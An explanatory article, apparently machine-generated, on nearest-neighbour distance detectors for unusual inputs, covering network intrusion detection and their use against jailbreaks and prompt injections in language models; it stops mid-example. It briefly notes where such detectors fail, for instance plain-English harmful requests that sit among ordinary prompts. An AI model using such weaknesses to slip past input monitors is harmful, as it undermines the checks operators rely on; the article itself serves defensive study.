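# Nearest-Neighbour Distance as a Training-Free Detector of Unusual or Attack-Like Inputs to AI Systems

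## How a nearest-neighbour detector works

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a new input by its distance from stored examples. In the most common form, the stored examples are ordinary inputs, and the detector raises an alarm when a new input lies far from them. Security teams have long used the method on network traffic. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to try to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training, and prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document for the model to read.

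A company that runs a network or a chatbot has many records of ordinary use but few or no examples of future attacks, and it must score every input as it arrives. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, describe this situation for tables of data such as bank transactions and network logs. Anomalies are rare and nobody knows their structure in advance, so the operator cannot train a classifier on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous inputs.

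Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others. They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure the deviation or how much of it counts as marked. A nearest-neighbour detector measures deviation as a distance between vectors and uses a threshold to decide whether it is marked.

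### Turning inputs into vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network, called an encoder, produces for an input. Similar inputs tend to get nearby vectors. Developers typically train text encoders to place the vectors of similar texts close together and those of dissimilar texts far apart.

A detector can also take its vectors from inside the language model it protects. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of internal values the model computes at one layer and one token position. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of the input, because it can depend on all the tokens before it.

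In network security the unit is the flow, meaning the packets exchanged in one network connection, summarised by features such as sizes, timing and direction. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for reporting flows, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share properties such as addresses and port numbers, and it notes that other definitions are in use. A flow record is already close to a row of numbers, so it can serve as a vector without any neural network. The operator first has to put the columns on a common scale, because otherwise a byte count in the millions will affect the distance far more than a duration of a few seconds.

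Whatever the source of the vectors, the stored ones form the reference set, against which the detector compares each new input.

### The rule and a worked example

Distance to the nearest neighbours is one of the oldest anomaly scores. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to the embeddings of image classifiers. Their procedure carries over to text almost unchanged:

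1. Run every reference example through the encoder once and store the vectors. Run each new input through the same encoder when it arrives.
2. Normalise: divide each vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Compute the distance from the new vector to the reference vectors and find the k nearest.
4. Take the distance to the k-th nearest as the score. Some detectors take the mean distance to all k instead.
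5. Raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

Both versions of step 4 are called k-NN distance. Bershtman and Cohen use the mean, while Sun and colleagues use the k-th distance and found that the two performed about the same on images.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, normalising the vectors (step 2) cut the share of unusual images that the detector missed by 61%. Their encoder gave ordinary images longer vectors than unusual ones. Without normalising, two ordinary images could be far apart simply because both vectors were long, but the detector needs ordinary images to be close together.

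Normalising also ties distance to cosine similarity, the usual measure of likeness between texts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors x and y of length 1, expanding the square gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2(1 − cosine similarity).

Suppose a new prompt's three nearest reference examples have cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 to it. The squared distances are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the distances are 0.32, 0.45 and 0.63. Their mean is 0.47. Whether the prompt raises an alarm depends on which of these numbers the operator uses and where the threshold sits:

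| Score | Value | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 0.32 | pass | pass | pass |
| Second nearest (k = 2) | 0.45 | alarm | pass | pass |
| Third nearest (k = 3) | 0.63 | alarm | alarm | pass |
| Mean of the three | 0.47 | alarm | pass | pass |

With k = 1, one similar example is enough to make a prompt look ordinary, while k = 3 requires three. The columns of the table are a little artificial, because ordinary prompts also get larger scores as k grows, so an operator who changes k should reset the threshold. The usual way is to score a batch of ordinary inputs kept out of the reference set and pick a value above most of their scores. With 1,000 such inputs, setting the threshold at the 950th-lowest score lets about 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Sun and colleagues set theirs this way, using no unusual examples.

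A threshold chosen for one encoder does not transfer to another. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that related texts, even those with opposite sentiments, typically have cosine similarities within a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide. In the example, a drop of 0.05 in similarity, from 0.95 to 0.90, raised the distance from 0.32 to 0.45 and changed the decision.

Because of the identity, searching by cosine similarity and searching by distance return the same neighbours in the same order. However, a detector that averages similarities can rank two inputs differently from one that averages distances, because the mean similarity does not convert exactly to the mean distance. In the example, the mean similarity of 0.883 corresponds to a distance of 0.48, but the mean distance is 0.47.

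The score works because it is a crude estimate of density. For n reference vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, let r be the distance from the new input to its k-th neighbour. The density of ordinary inputs around that point is roughly proportional to k / (n · rᵐ⁻¹), so a large r means that ordinary inputs are sparse there. Sun and colleagues prove that, if unusual inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense region, a threshold on r gives the same decisions as the ideal classifier would from this density estimate. That assumption is a modelling convenience, and real attacks are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

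Because k and n enter the formula as a ratio, a smaller reference set calls for a smaller k. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Sun and colleagues got their best results with k = 1,000 when they used the whole reference set and with k = 10 when they used a random 1% of it. The two versions performed about equally well.

### Benign-only and labelled reference sets

Everything so far assumes a benign-only reference, meaning a reference set that contains only ordinary inputs, so a large distance triggers an alert. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set of about 40,000 safe prompts, though its score combines several statistics about each prompt's neighbourhood instead of using distance alone. This approach can catch attacks that the operator has never seen. However, it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different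 source or process than the reference set and are not necessarily harmful.

A labelled reference set includes known attacks, and the detector flags inputs that are close to them. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, store only attacks, in the form of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. Their detector finds the stored prompt with the highest cosine similarity to the new prompt and blocks the new prompt if that similarity reaches a threshold. One of their thresholds is 0.66, which by the identity above blocks anything within a distance of 0.82 of a known attack. Azov and colleagues store both benign and malicious examples and count the labels among the k nearest. If four of five neighbours at one layer are malicious, the score for that layer is 0.8, and the detector averages these scores over a range of layers.

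A benign-only detector therefore flags a prompt that is far from every stored example, while a detector like Alanova and colleagues' lets it through. A detector that counts labels always has k neighbours to count, however distant, so its decision on such a prompt depends on the labels of whichever examples are nearest.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks:

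| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 95 out of 185, or 51%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, here 10%. Precision drops as the base rate drops, even when the TPR and FPR stay the same.

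TPR and FPR both change with the threshold, so researchers often fix one and report the other. FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. It is 10% in the table. Ganguly and colleagues use the term this way.

Many papers use nearly the same name for a different measure. Sun and colleagues count ordinary inputs as the positive class, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then report the share of unusual inputs that also pass. For the detector in the table, the operator would raise the threshold until only 45 of the 900 benign inputs set it off. If 20 of the 100 attacks then got through, the reported figure would be 20%, though the detector and data are the same. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain both conventions in *Out-of-Distribution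 Detection on Graphs*. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two attacks score 0.63 and 0.45 and two benign inputs score 0.50 and 0.32, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is convenient for ranking methods, but an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, usually one with very few false alarms. Because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the one the operator uses.

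### What "training-free" leaves to choose

Researchers call a detector training-free when it uses a frozen encoder that was trained earlier for another purpose and gets no gradient updates for the detection task. *TRACE* (2026), a detector for graph data, scores a graph by the same mean distance to benign examples, but it is not training-free because it first trains its encoder for detection.

A training-free detector can still need careful design. In Bershtman and Cohen's tests of a frozen model for tabular data, design choices improved detection far more than training did. They used 47 datasets, with some undetected anomalies left in the reference set. Plain nearest-neighbour distance on the model's embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.741, barely above the 0.739 for the same distance on the raw columns. Several changes to how they extracted the embeddings and weighted the reference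 examples raised the average to 0.797 without altering the model's weights. Fine-tuning the model then added only 0.003. These results are for tables and may not hold for prompts.

The encoder is the first of those choices. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 text encoders on phrases such as "3 meters", for which the correct distances are known. The two models they examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. Across all 24, the encoders ranked pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and newer or larger models were not clearly better. Physical quantities are a narrow test, but an operator who assumes that distance reflects meaning should check that assumption on the kind of text the detector will see.

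If the vectors come from inside a model, the operator must also choose which layer or layers to use. Bershtman and Cohen average over the last four of their model's 24 blocks and found that earlier blocks did worse. Azov and colleagues use validation data to select a range of layers. How much the number of neighbours matters depends on the setting. Bershtman and Cohen chose k = 50 and found that nearby values did about as well.

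Reference examples need to be chosen more carefully than they usually are. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested a nearest-neighbour detector on surveillance video and found an AUROC of 0.707 when the reference and test footage came from the same dataset. Across datasets it fell to 0.505, which is about chance. A different distance formula on the same embeddings fell just as far, so the problem was the frozen features, which mostly captured what a particular scene looks like. Detection also gets worse when a supposedly benign reference set contains attacks, because later attacks of the same kind then have close neighbours and pass as normal. In Bershtman and Cohen's tests, distance on the raw columns scored 0.851 with a clean reference and 0.739 with a contaminated one.

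The last step is to set the threshold, which Sun and colleagues do using only ordinary data. Alanova and colleagues also call their method training-free, but they need labelled attacks to find the threshold that catches the most attacks while flagging at most 1% of benign prompts. Neither method changes any weights, but the second detector is still fitted to known attacks, so its threshold may work poorly on new ones.

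## Flagging malicious network traffic by its distance from benign flows

For more than twenty years, researchers have scored network traffic by its distance from normal traffic. They have reported many good results on test data, but for most of that time few operators used the method, mainly because of false alarms. Some recent systems produce fewer false alarms by defining normal traffic more narrowly.

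### From packets to a distance

The older way to turn a flow into a vector is to compute statistics that experts consider informative. *Pareto-optimal quantum kernel selection for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) gives a typical list for detecting beaconing, in which malware on an infected machine repeatedly contacts its operator's server. The list includes the flow's duration, the number of packets in each direction, the mean, spread and skew of packet lengths, the packets and bytes per second, the gaps between packets, and the ratio of packets received to packets sent.

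The gaps between packets are useful because they tend to be regular when a program contacts a remote server on a schedule. Suppose the average packet length in a company's ordinary flows has a mean of 800 bytes and a standard deviation of 200, and the variability of the gaps (their standard deviation divided by their mean) has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The operator rescales each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A flow with 900-byte packets and nearly regular gaps, with a variability of 0.1, becomes the vector (0.5, −2.8). If the nearest benign flow is at (0.4, −0.3), the distance is 2.5, and nearly all of it comes from the timing.

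Adding features can hide this signal. Suppose the operator adds twenty columns unrelated to attacks, and neighbouring flows typically differ by about 1 in each. The suspicious flow now scores √(20 + 6.3), or about 5.1, while an ordinary flow that matches its neighbour on length and timing scores √20, or about 4.5. Dropping uninformative columns therefore helps. *Pareto-optimal quantum kernel selection for unsupervised anomaly detection* does this by hierarchical clustering without attack labels, so an operator with no recorded attacks can also use the procedure.

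### Early detectors and why few operators used them

The distance scores came from database research. In 1998 Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng defined an outlier as a record with too few others within a set distance. Two years later Sridhar Ramaswamy, Rajeev Rastogi and Kyuseok Shim ranked records by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour, so users no longer had to pick a distance in advance. Neither definition requires a model of how the data are distributed.

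Eskin, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *A Geometric Framework for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, applied k-NN distance to intrusion detection. Their data had no labels, so the method relied on attacks being too rare to form dense groups. Dokas, Ertoz and colleagues (2002), in *Data Mining for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained classifiers to recognise known intrusions and their variations, and used outlier detection for new attacks.

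A single distance threshold works badly when some kinds of traffic are more uniform than others. Automatic backups might produce nearly identical flows, while web browsing produces varied ones. A tampered backup can then be closer to its neighbours than an ordinary web visit is to its own, so any threshold low enough to catch the backup also flags the web visit. The local outlier factor (2000) addresses this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Another solution is to compare backups only with other backups, which is roughly what the most successful recent system does.

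By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but operators had deployed very few. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. They also noted that an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and that a single missed attack can do serious damage. Ordinary traffic varies a great deal even within one network, and good test data are scarce. They also described a "semantic gap", in which the detector flags a flow as unusual but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Their advice included keeping a detector's scope narrow and being clear about which attacks it is meant to find.

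### Learned encoders

Many researchers now replace the hand-made statistics with a neural network, such as an encoder trained on the monitored network's own benign flows. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such encoders on Lycos2017, a dataset of about 1.8 million flows. Seven of them were used to score each flow by its distance to the nearest benign training flow, and their average AUROC over 13 types of attack ranged from 0.88 to 0.91.

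Scores varied widely between attacks. All seven scored above 0.92 on distributed denial-of-service floods, in which many machines overwhelm a server with traffic. They scored between 0.50 and 0.63, in some cases no better than chance, on a slow variant that ties up a web server by sending requests very gradually.

The eighth encoder, CLAN, averaged 0.96 and scored 0.99 on the slow attack. Encoders are usually trained to place a flow and its altered copies close together and push other flows away, which spreads benign traffic across the space. CLAN's training instead treats altered copies as stand-ins for attacks, pushes them away, and gathers benign flows into one cluster. A flow's score is its distance from the centre of that cluster. The comparison shows how much a distance score depends on which flows the encoder was trained to place close together. Because the encoder and the score both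 changed, it doesn't show that distance to a centre is better than nearest-neighbour distance in general.

CLAN's score also takes less computation because it needs only one distance per flow, whereas an exact nearest-neighbour search over this training set compares each new flow with more than 500,000 benign ones. Wilkie and colleagues point out that a detector may have to process millions of flows a day.

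The other option is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on varied traffic that the operator uses without further training. This is the closest equivalent to using a frozen text encoder on prompts. *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) tested this option with netFound, a traffic model with about 781 million parameters. NetVAD keeps netFound frozen but adds a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses netFound's representation of a flow and then reconstructs it. Fürst and colleagues trained the autoencoder on benign flows alone, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

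NetVAD's input excludes addresses, ports, timestamps and packet contents. In ToN-IoT, one of its two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices, dedicated machines with fixed addresses generated the attacks, so a detector with access to addresses could score well by recognising those machines. NetVAD's threshold was set using 1,287 benign flows and 2,000 attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. NetVAD needs no attacks for training, but in this setup it needed them for calibration.

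The table gives the reported macro F1 for NetVAD and several simpler alternatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each attack type, so rare types count as much as common ones. Among the alternatives, an isolation forest scores a point by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around the benign examples.

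| Detector | ToN-IoT | IoT-23 |
|---|---|---|
| NetVAD | 95.9% | 47.6% |
| NetVAD without pretraining | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Isolation forest on flow features | 88.9% | 17.5% |
| Isolation forest on frozen embeddings | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| One-class SVM on flow statistics | 45.8% | 0.18% |
| One-class SVM on frozen embeddings | 61.2% | 33.9% |

Pretraining clearly helped NetVAD, which did very poorly without it. The frozen embeddings made the isolation forest worse and the one-class SVM better, but even with them, both detectors stayed well below NetVAD. Fürst and colleagues did not test k-NN distance on the embeddings, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well it would do.

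The NetVAD paper quotes an earlier k-NN result on flow features by Matt Gorbett, Hossein Shirazi and Indrakshi Ray, with an AUROC of 0.973 on ToN-IoT and 0.970 on IoT-23, compared with 0.980 and 0.840 for NetVAD. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier detector also used packet contents, and AUROC can hide poor performance at low false positive rates. Still, it gives no reason to think that a large pretrained encoder always beats a simple distance on well-chosen features.

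NetVAD performed worst on port scans in IoT-23, catching 3.4% of them. In these scans, an attacker sends single packets to find out which services a machine offers. A one-packet flow has so little structure that the autoencoder reconstructs it easily. The sign of a scan is the number of such packets sent to different ports, which a detector can't measure if it scores one flow at a time.

Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, offer a possible reason why simple detectors struggle with frozen traffic embeddings. They examined four models, including netFound, on five datasets and found that the embeddings of two flows had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, which is a distance of only 0.53 after normalisation. For one model, NetMamba, similarity reached 0.99 on real backbone traffic, a distance of 0.14. This crowding leaves little distance to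 separate malicious flows from benign ones, though it does not by itself change which neighbours are nearest.

Removing correlations between the dimensions of NetMamba's embeddings raised a simple classifier's F1 by 0.35 on one dataset and 0.03 on another, while the gain on a third varied too much to interpret. The experiments did not include a nearest-neighbour detector, though the same correction would be easy to try with one.

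They also replaced the packet contents and measured how far the embeddings moved. netFound's embeddings hardly moved, but in the other three models, similarity to the original dropped to between 0.18 and 0.62. Distance in those three models therefore partly reflects content that is often encrypted in practice.

### Retrieving known attacks in three views

*MalRAG* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest neighbours to identify the type of attack in flows that another intrusion detector has already flagged. Its labelled reference set holds known malicious flows, stored in three views: packet contents, the sequence of packet lengths, and the gaps between packets.

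For each new flow, MalRAG searches only stored flows that use the same protocol. It retrieves the five nearest neighbours in each view and discards any that are too far away. The cutoff depends on how much flows of the same attack type and protocol normally differ from one another, so more varied types get a looser cutoff. A frozen language model receives the remaining neighbours with their labels and either picks a known type or classifies the attack as new.

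MalRAG's macro F1 for known types was 0.93, 0.99 and 0.94 on three datasets. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues removed the retrieval step, so the language model judged the raw flow without neighbours, and F1 fell to 0.50, 0.02 and 0.30. The language model also contributed, because replacing it with a smaller one, Llama 3 8B, cut F1 on the first dataset to 0.68. However, the tests did not include a simple vote among the neighbours, so they don't show whether a language model is necessary.

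MalRAG could not replace a benign-only detector, because its database is built to tell attacks apart. It labels a flow as a new attack if the flow is far from everything stored, which makes sense only because an earlier detector has already flagged the flow as suspicious. A harmless flow that reached MalRAG by mistake would probably also be far from everything stored and get the same label.

### The complaint about false alarms

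That earlier detector still has the old problem of false alarms. Wilkie and colleagues say in both their original paper and its follow-up, *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026), that detectors trained only on benign traffic raise too many false alarms for practical use. They cite earlier research for this and did not survey working networks, but the arithmetic supports them. On a network with two million flows a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 20,000 daily false alarms.

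According to the 2026 paper, new services are a common cause of false alarms. When a company installs a new video-conferencing tool, for example, every call is far from the stored benign flows, even though it is harmless.

Wilkie, Hindy and their co-authors abandon benign-only detection. They train an encoder with as few as ten examples of each attack type, then classify flows by their nearest labelled neighbours. They report much lower false positive rates than the anomaly detectors they compared it with. But the method requires examples of each attack, which an operator won't have when a new one first appears.

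### IDSMorph: a separate normal region for each service

In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep the benign reference but narrow it and update it continuously. They build on the observation that requests to one service look alike even when their contents differ. Across ten Google searches for different terms, the correlation between visits was about 0.6 for packet contents and about 0.99 for packet sizes. Each search loads similar page components in a similar order.

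IDSMorph has two encoders. The flow encoder uses the size, direction and timing of each packet and ignores the contents. Fu and colleagues hid, reordered, deleted and duplicated packets, and trained the encoder to give the altered flow nearly the same embedding as the original. The embedding therefore changes little when a network loses or delays packets. The interaction encoder works on a graph that links clients to the services they use, and its embedding combines a flow with the behaviour of the machines at both ends. This helps detect attackers whose individual flows look normal but whose overall pattern of use is unusual.

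IDSMorph uses two encoders pretrained on one day of unlabelled internet backbone traffic from the MAWI archive. Pretraining took less than five minutes on one graphics card, and the encoders stay frozen afterwards. IDSMorph is therefore training-free once deployed, but its encoders were trained on the same kind of data the detector receives, with the aim of capturing the similarities it needs. A general-purpose text encoder applied to prompts lacks this task-specific training.

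On a live network, detection works as follows:

1. Group flows into services by how they behave. Addresses and ports are not enough, because one server can host several services.
2. Within each service, run DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated points out.
3. Take the centre of the largest cluster as normal for that service.
4. Flag a flow if its distance from the centre exceeds a threshold.
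5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as new traffic arrives, and compare each new centre with the stored ones. If the centres have been drifting, adopt the new one. If they have been stable, estimate the centre from its history, so that a brief disturbance has little effect.

IDSMorph uses density clustering, which relies on close neighbours, to find the normal region, but it scores a flow by its distance to a centre rather than with a plain k-NN score. It also builds regions from similar services on other servers and from client behaviour, both within one service and across all services. A flow that falls outside even one of these regions raises an alarm.

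Fu and colleagues compared IDSMorph with 16 other detectors on 14 public datasets that cover more than a hundred types of attack. IDSMorph's overall AUROC was 0.9994, and the next best was 0.9356. They also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the rest. The other detectors' F1 scores fell by an average of 55 points on a 100-point scale. IDSMorph's fell by no more than 0.12 points according to the abstract, but no more than 1 point according to the body of the paper.

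Some of that gap comes from the test's design, because IDSMorph builds its normal regions from unlabelled traffic on the new network, while the other detectors kept what they had learned on the old one. But the others were still more than 34 points behind when given labels for 5% of the new data, so access to the new network doesn't explain the whole gap.

Tests that remove one part at a time reveal more about why IDSMorph works. F1 fell by 6.75 points without the flow encoder, 13.31 without the interaction encoder, and 21.42 without the updated regions. It fell most, by 29.85 points, when a single region replaced the separate ones. With embeddings of this quality, the choice of which flows to compare affected F1 more than how IDSMorph encoded them.

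Fu and colleagues ran IDSMorph for a month on a research organisation's network while a team of testers attacked internal systems, choosing when and how to do so. The network produced 2.27 billion traffic records, of which less than 0.0005% were malicious or anomalous. IDSMorph caught all the recorded attacks with a precision of 0.9999. If the percentage refers to the number of records, at most about 11,000 were malicious, and that precision allows for roughly one false alarm in the month. When they added backbone traffic to make the background more varied, IDSMorph's F1 stayed above 99%, while false alarms pushed the other detectors' F1 below 5%.

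If results like these hold on other networks, the old complaint no longer applies to every detector that learns normality without attack labels. But as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, a record of the testers' attacks doesn't prove that all the other traffic was benign. Performance also depends on how similar two flows must be to count as the same service. F1 was 0.9994 at a similarity threshold of 0.90, but it dropped to 0.91 at 0.80 and to 0.96 at 0.95.

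The method also assumes that benign flows form the largest cluster, which may not be true if an attacker generates most of a service's traffic. Rarely used services may have too few flows to define a region, and IDSMorph skips comparisons that need one. Attackers can also imitate normal traffic. The imitation attacks in the tests lowered IDSMorph's F1 by less than 3 points, but an attacker who copied a client's behaviour across many services might be harder to detect.

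### Three conditions to check for prompts

Network traffic has properties that make this approach easier, and prompts may not share them. An operator can test whether prompts have each property before relying on a detector.

Software on both ends of a connection produces packets according to fixed protocol rules, so benign flows fill a small part of the space of possible flows. In the Google searches, however, the packet sizes were regular but the contents varied much more. A prompt is almost entirely content, so ordinary prompts may not be constrained enough for this method. To check, an operator can hold some ordinary prompts out of the reference set and compute their k-NN distances, then do the same for harmless text from unrelated sources, such as news articles. If the two sets of distances largely overlap, the reference set does not mark out a region specific to the application, and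 a large distance is weak evidence that a prompt is unusual or an attack.

For this method to work, a service's benign inputs also have to stay similar over time. Ten searches cannot show that they do, which is one reason IDSMorph keeps updating its regions. Those regions were less stable for HTTP/2, which mixes several streams of data in one connection. To check this for prompts, the operator can set a threshold that 95% of held-out benign prompts from one month pass, then apply it unchanged to benign prompts from the next month. If many more than 5% of those raise an alarm, ordinary use is changing faster than the reference set.

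Finally, the operator needs to be able to define normality separately for each service. A company whose chatbot has separate entry points for refunds and technical support can give each its own reference set. A general-purpose chatbot receives all its requests through one text box, so its operator would have to infer the groups from the prompts, and IDSMorph's results show how much a poor grouping can worsen detection. The operator can test whether grouping helps by scoring the same benign prompts and attacks twice, once against a pooled reference set and once against the set for their own group. If separate sets don't lower the false positive rate at the same true positive rate, the prompts lack the structure behind IDSMorph's largest gain.

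## Scoring prompts by their distance from safe examples

Prompts do not follow protocol rules as network packets do, so it takes experiments to find out whether distance from ordinary use is a good sign of an attack. So far, plain k-NN distance has detected some kinds of unusual text well but has done badly on jailbreaks. A more elaborate detector called T3 does much better on several benchmarks but fails on others, and it gets much of its accuracy from comparing each prompt with the other prompts in the test.

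### The start in image recognition

The current work on prompts builds on a 2022 study in which Sun and colleagues applied the k-th nearest neighbour (k-NN) distance to the features of image classifiers. The usual choice at the time was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean of a group, adjusted for how widely the group spreads in each direction. Detectors that use it typically assume that the image features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption statistically and found that the features did not meet it, whereas the k-NN distance does not require it.

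One comparison of the two distances used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With each threshold set to pass 95% of ordinary images, k-NN also let through an average of 29% of the images from five other collections, and Mahalanobis let through 38%. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five collections, but it let through 68% and 84% of the images in the other two, where k-NN let through 19% and 48%. When the network's training had pulled images of the same class together, the averages fell to 11% for k-NN and 17% for Mahalanobis. On ImageNet, k-NN's lead was 25 percentage points.

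Sun and colleagues had trained these networks on the ordinary images and their class labels. An operator who uses a frozen general-purpose text encoder doesn't have that advantage.

### Plain k-NN on text embeddings

In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested k-NN and seven other detectors on six text datasets. In each dataset, they treated one class as normal and made the other rare by cutting it to roughly 3% of the total. They used eight encoders, ranging from BERT, a 2018 model, to OpenAI's commercial embedding models. The table shows k-NN's lowest and highest AUROC across the eight encoders, after a search for good settings.

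| Unusual texts | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Spam text messages | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| False news about COVID-19 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| False political statements | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The method worked when the unusual texts looked different on the surface. For example, the vector for a spam email advertising painkillers in deliberately mangled spelling fell at the edge of the data. But the vector for a tweet accusing the whole #MeToo movement of racism fell among those for ordinary tweets. Cao and colleagues suggest that hate speech often depends on sarcasm, cultural references and context, which the embeddings capture poorly.

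Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance on spam text messages. With OpenAI's largest encoder, the AUROC was 0.17, which means that spam usually lay closer to its neighbours than ordinary messages did. Spam messages repeat the same phrases and links, so their vectors form tight clusters, and Cao and colleagues had left spam in the reference data. Removing it would probably fix this, but a detector that examined each embedding coordinate separately reached 0.88 on the same messages without a clean reference set.

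Despite this failure, k-NN was one of the two best-ranked detectors across the six datasets when Cao and colleagues used OpenAI's encoders. Xiao and Fan (2025) tested 33 embeddings of each dataset in *Text-ADBench* and reached a compatible conclusion. Detectors based on deep learning had no advantage over k-NN or a one-class SVM, and the quality of the embedding mattered a great deal. They also found a pattern in the results that was simple enough to predict many of them from a few measurements, so an operator could try a handful of encoders and detectors and estimate how the rest would do.

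These benchmarks cover spam, misinformation and abuse, but not jailbreaks. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues tested plain k-NN on jailbreaks as a baseline for their detector, T3.

### The four statistics in T3

T3 assumes that ordinary prompts occupy a concentrated region of embedding space, which Ganguly and colleagues call the typical set, and that attacks must fall outside it. They argue that a jailbreak has to depart from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for a prompt full of odd symbols or elaborate role-play, but less so for a harmful request in plain English. Their experiments include both kinds of prompt.

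The method comes from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), which used it to detect unusual and AI-generated images. T3 replaces the image encoders with three text encoders: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. According to the main text of the T3 paper, its roughly 40,000 reference prompts come in equal parts from three public collections of instructions and conversations (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant) and include nothing harmful or toxic. However, the appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot responses that Ganguly and colleagues describe as containing a lot of profanity.

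For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics about a prompt's neighbourhood. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the reference vectors and y the vector of the prompt, which arrives in a batch of n test prompts. Two radii matter:

- r(xᵢ) is the distance from the reference vector xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference vectors.
- s(y) is the distance from y to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts.

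Each radius defines a ball around its point. The statistics record which points fall inside which balls:

| Statistic | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Is the prompt inside the ball of any reference example? | 1 if ‖y − xᵢ‖ < r(xᵢ) for some i, otherwise 0 |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the prompt? | (number of i with ‖y − xᵢ‖ < r(xᵢ)) / (k · m) |
| Recall | What share of the reference examples are inside the prompt's own ball? | (number of i with ‖y − xᵢ‖ < s(y)) / m |
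| Coverage | Is any reference example inside the prompt's own ball? | 1 if ‖y − xᵢ‖ < s(y) for some i, otherwise 0 |

The names of these statistics come from research on image generators, where similar statistics measure how realistic and varied generated images are. Precision here does not mean the share of alarms that are real attacks.

Suppose, for example, that the vectors are points on a line, k is 1, and the reference examples are at 0, 1 and 3. Each reference example's radius is the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, so the radii are 1, 1 and 2. A batch contains prompts at 1.6, 9 and 9.5.

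The prompt at 1.6 is inside the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. The nearest other prompt in the batch is 7.4 away, and all three reference examples are within that distance, so its recall and coverage are both 1. The prompt at 9 is outside every reference ball. Its own ball has a radius of 0.5, the distance to the prompt at 9.5, and contains no reference examples, so all four of its statistics are 0.

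Now remove the prompt at 9.5 from the batch:

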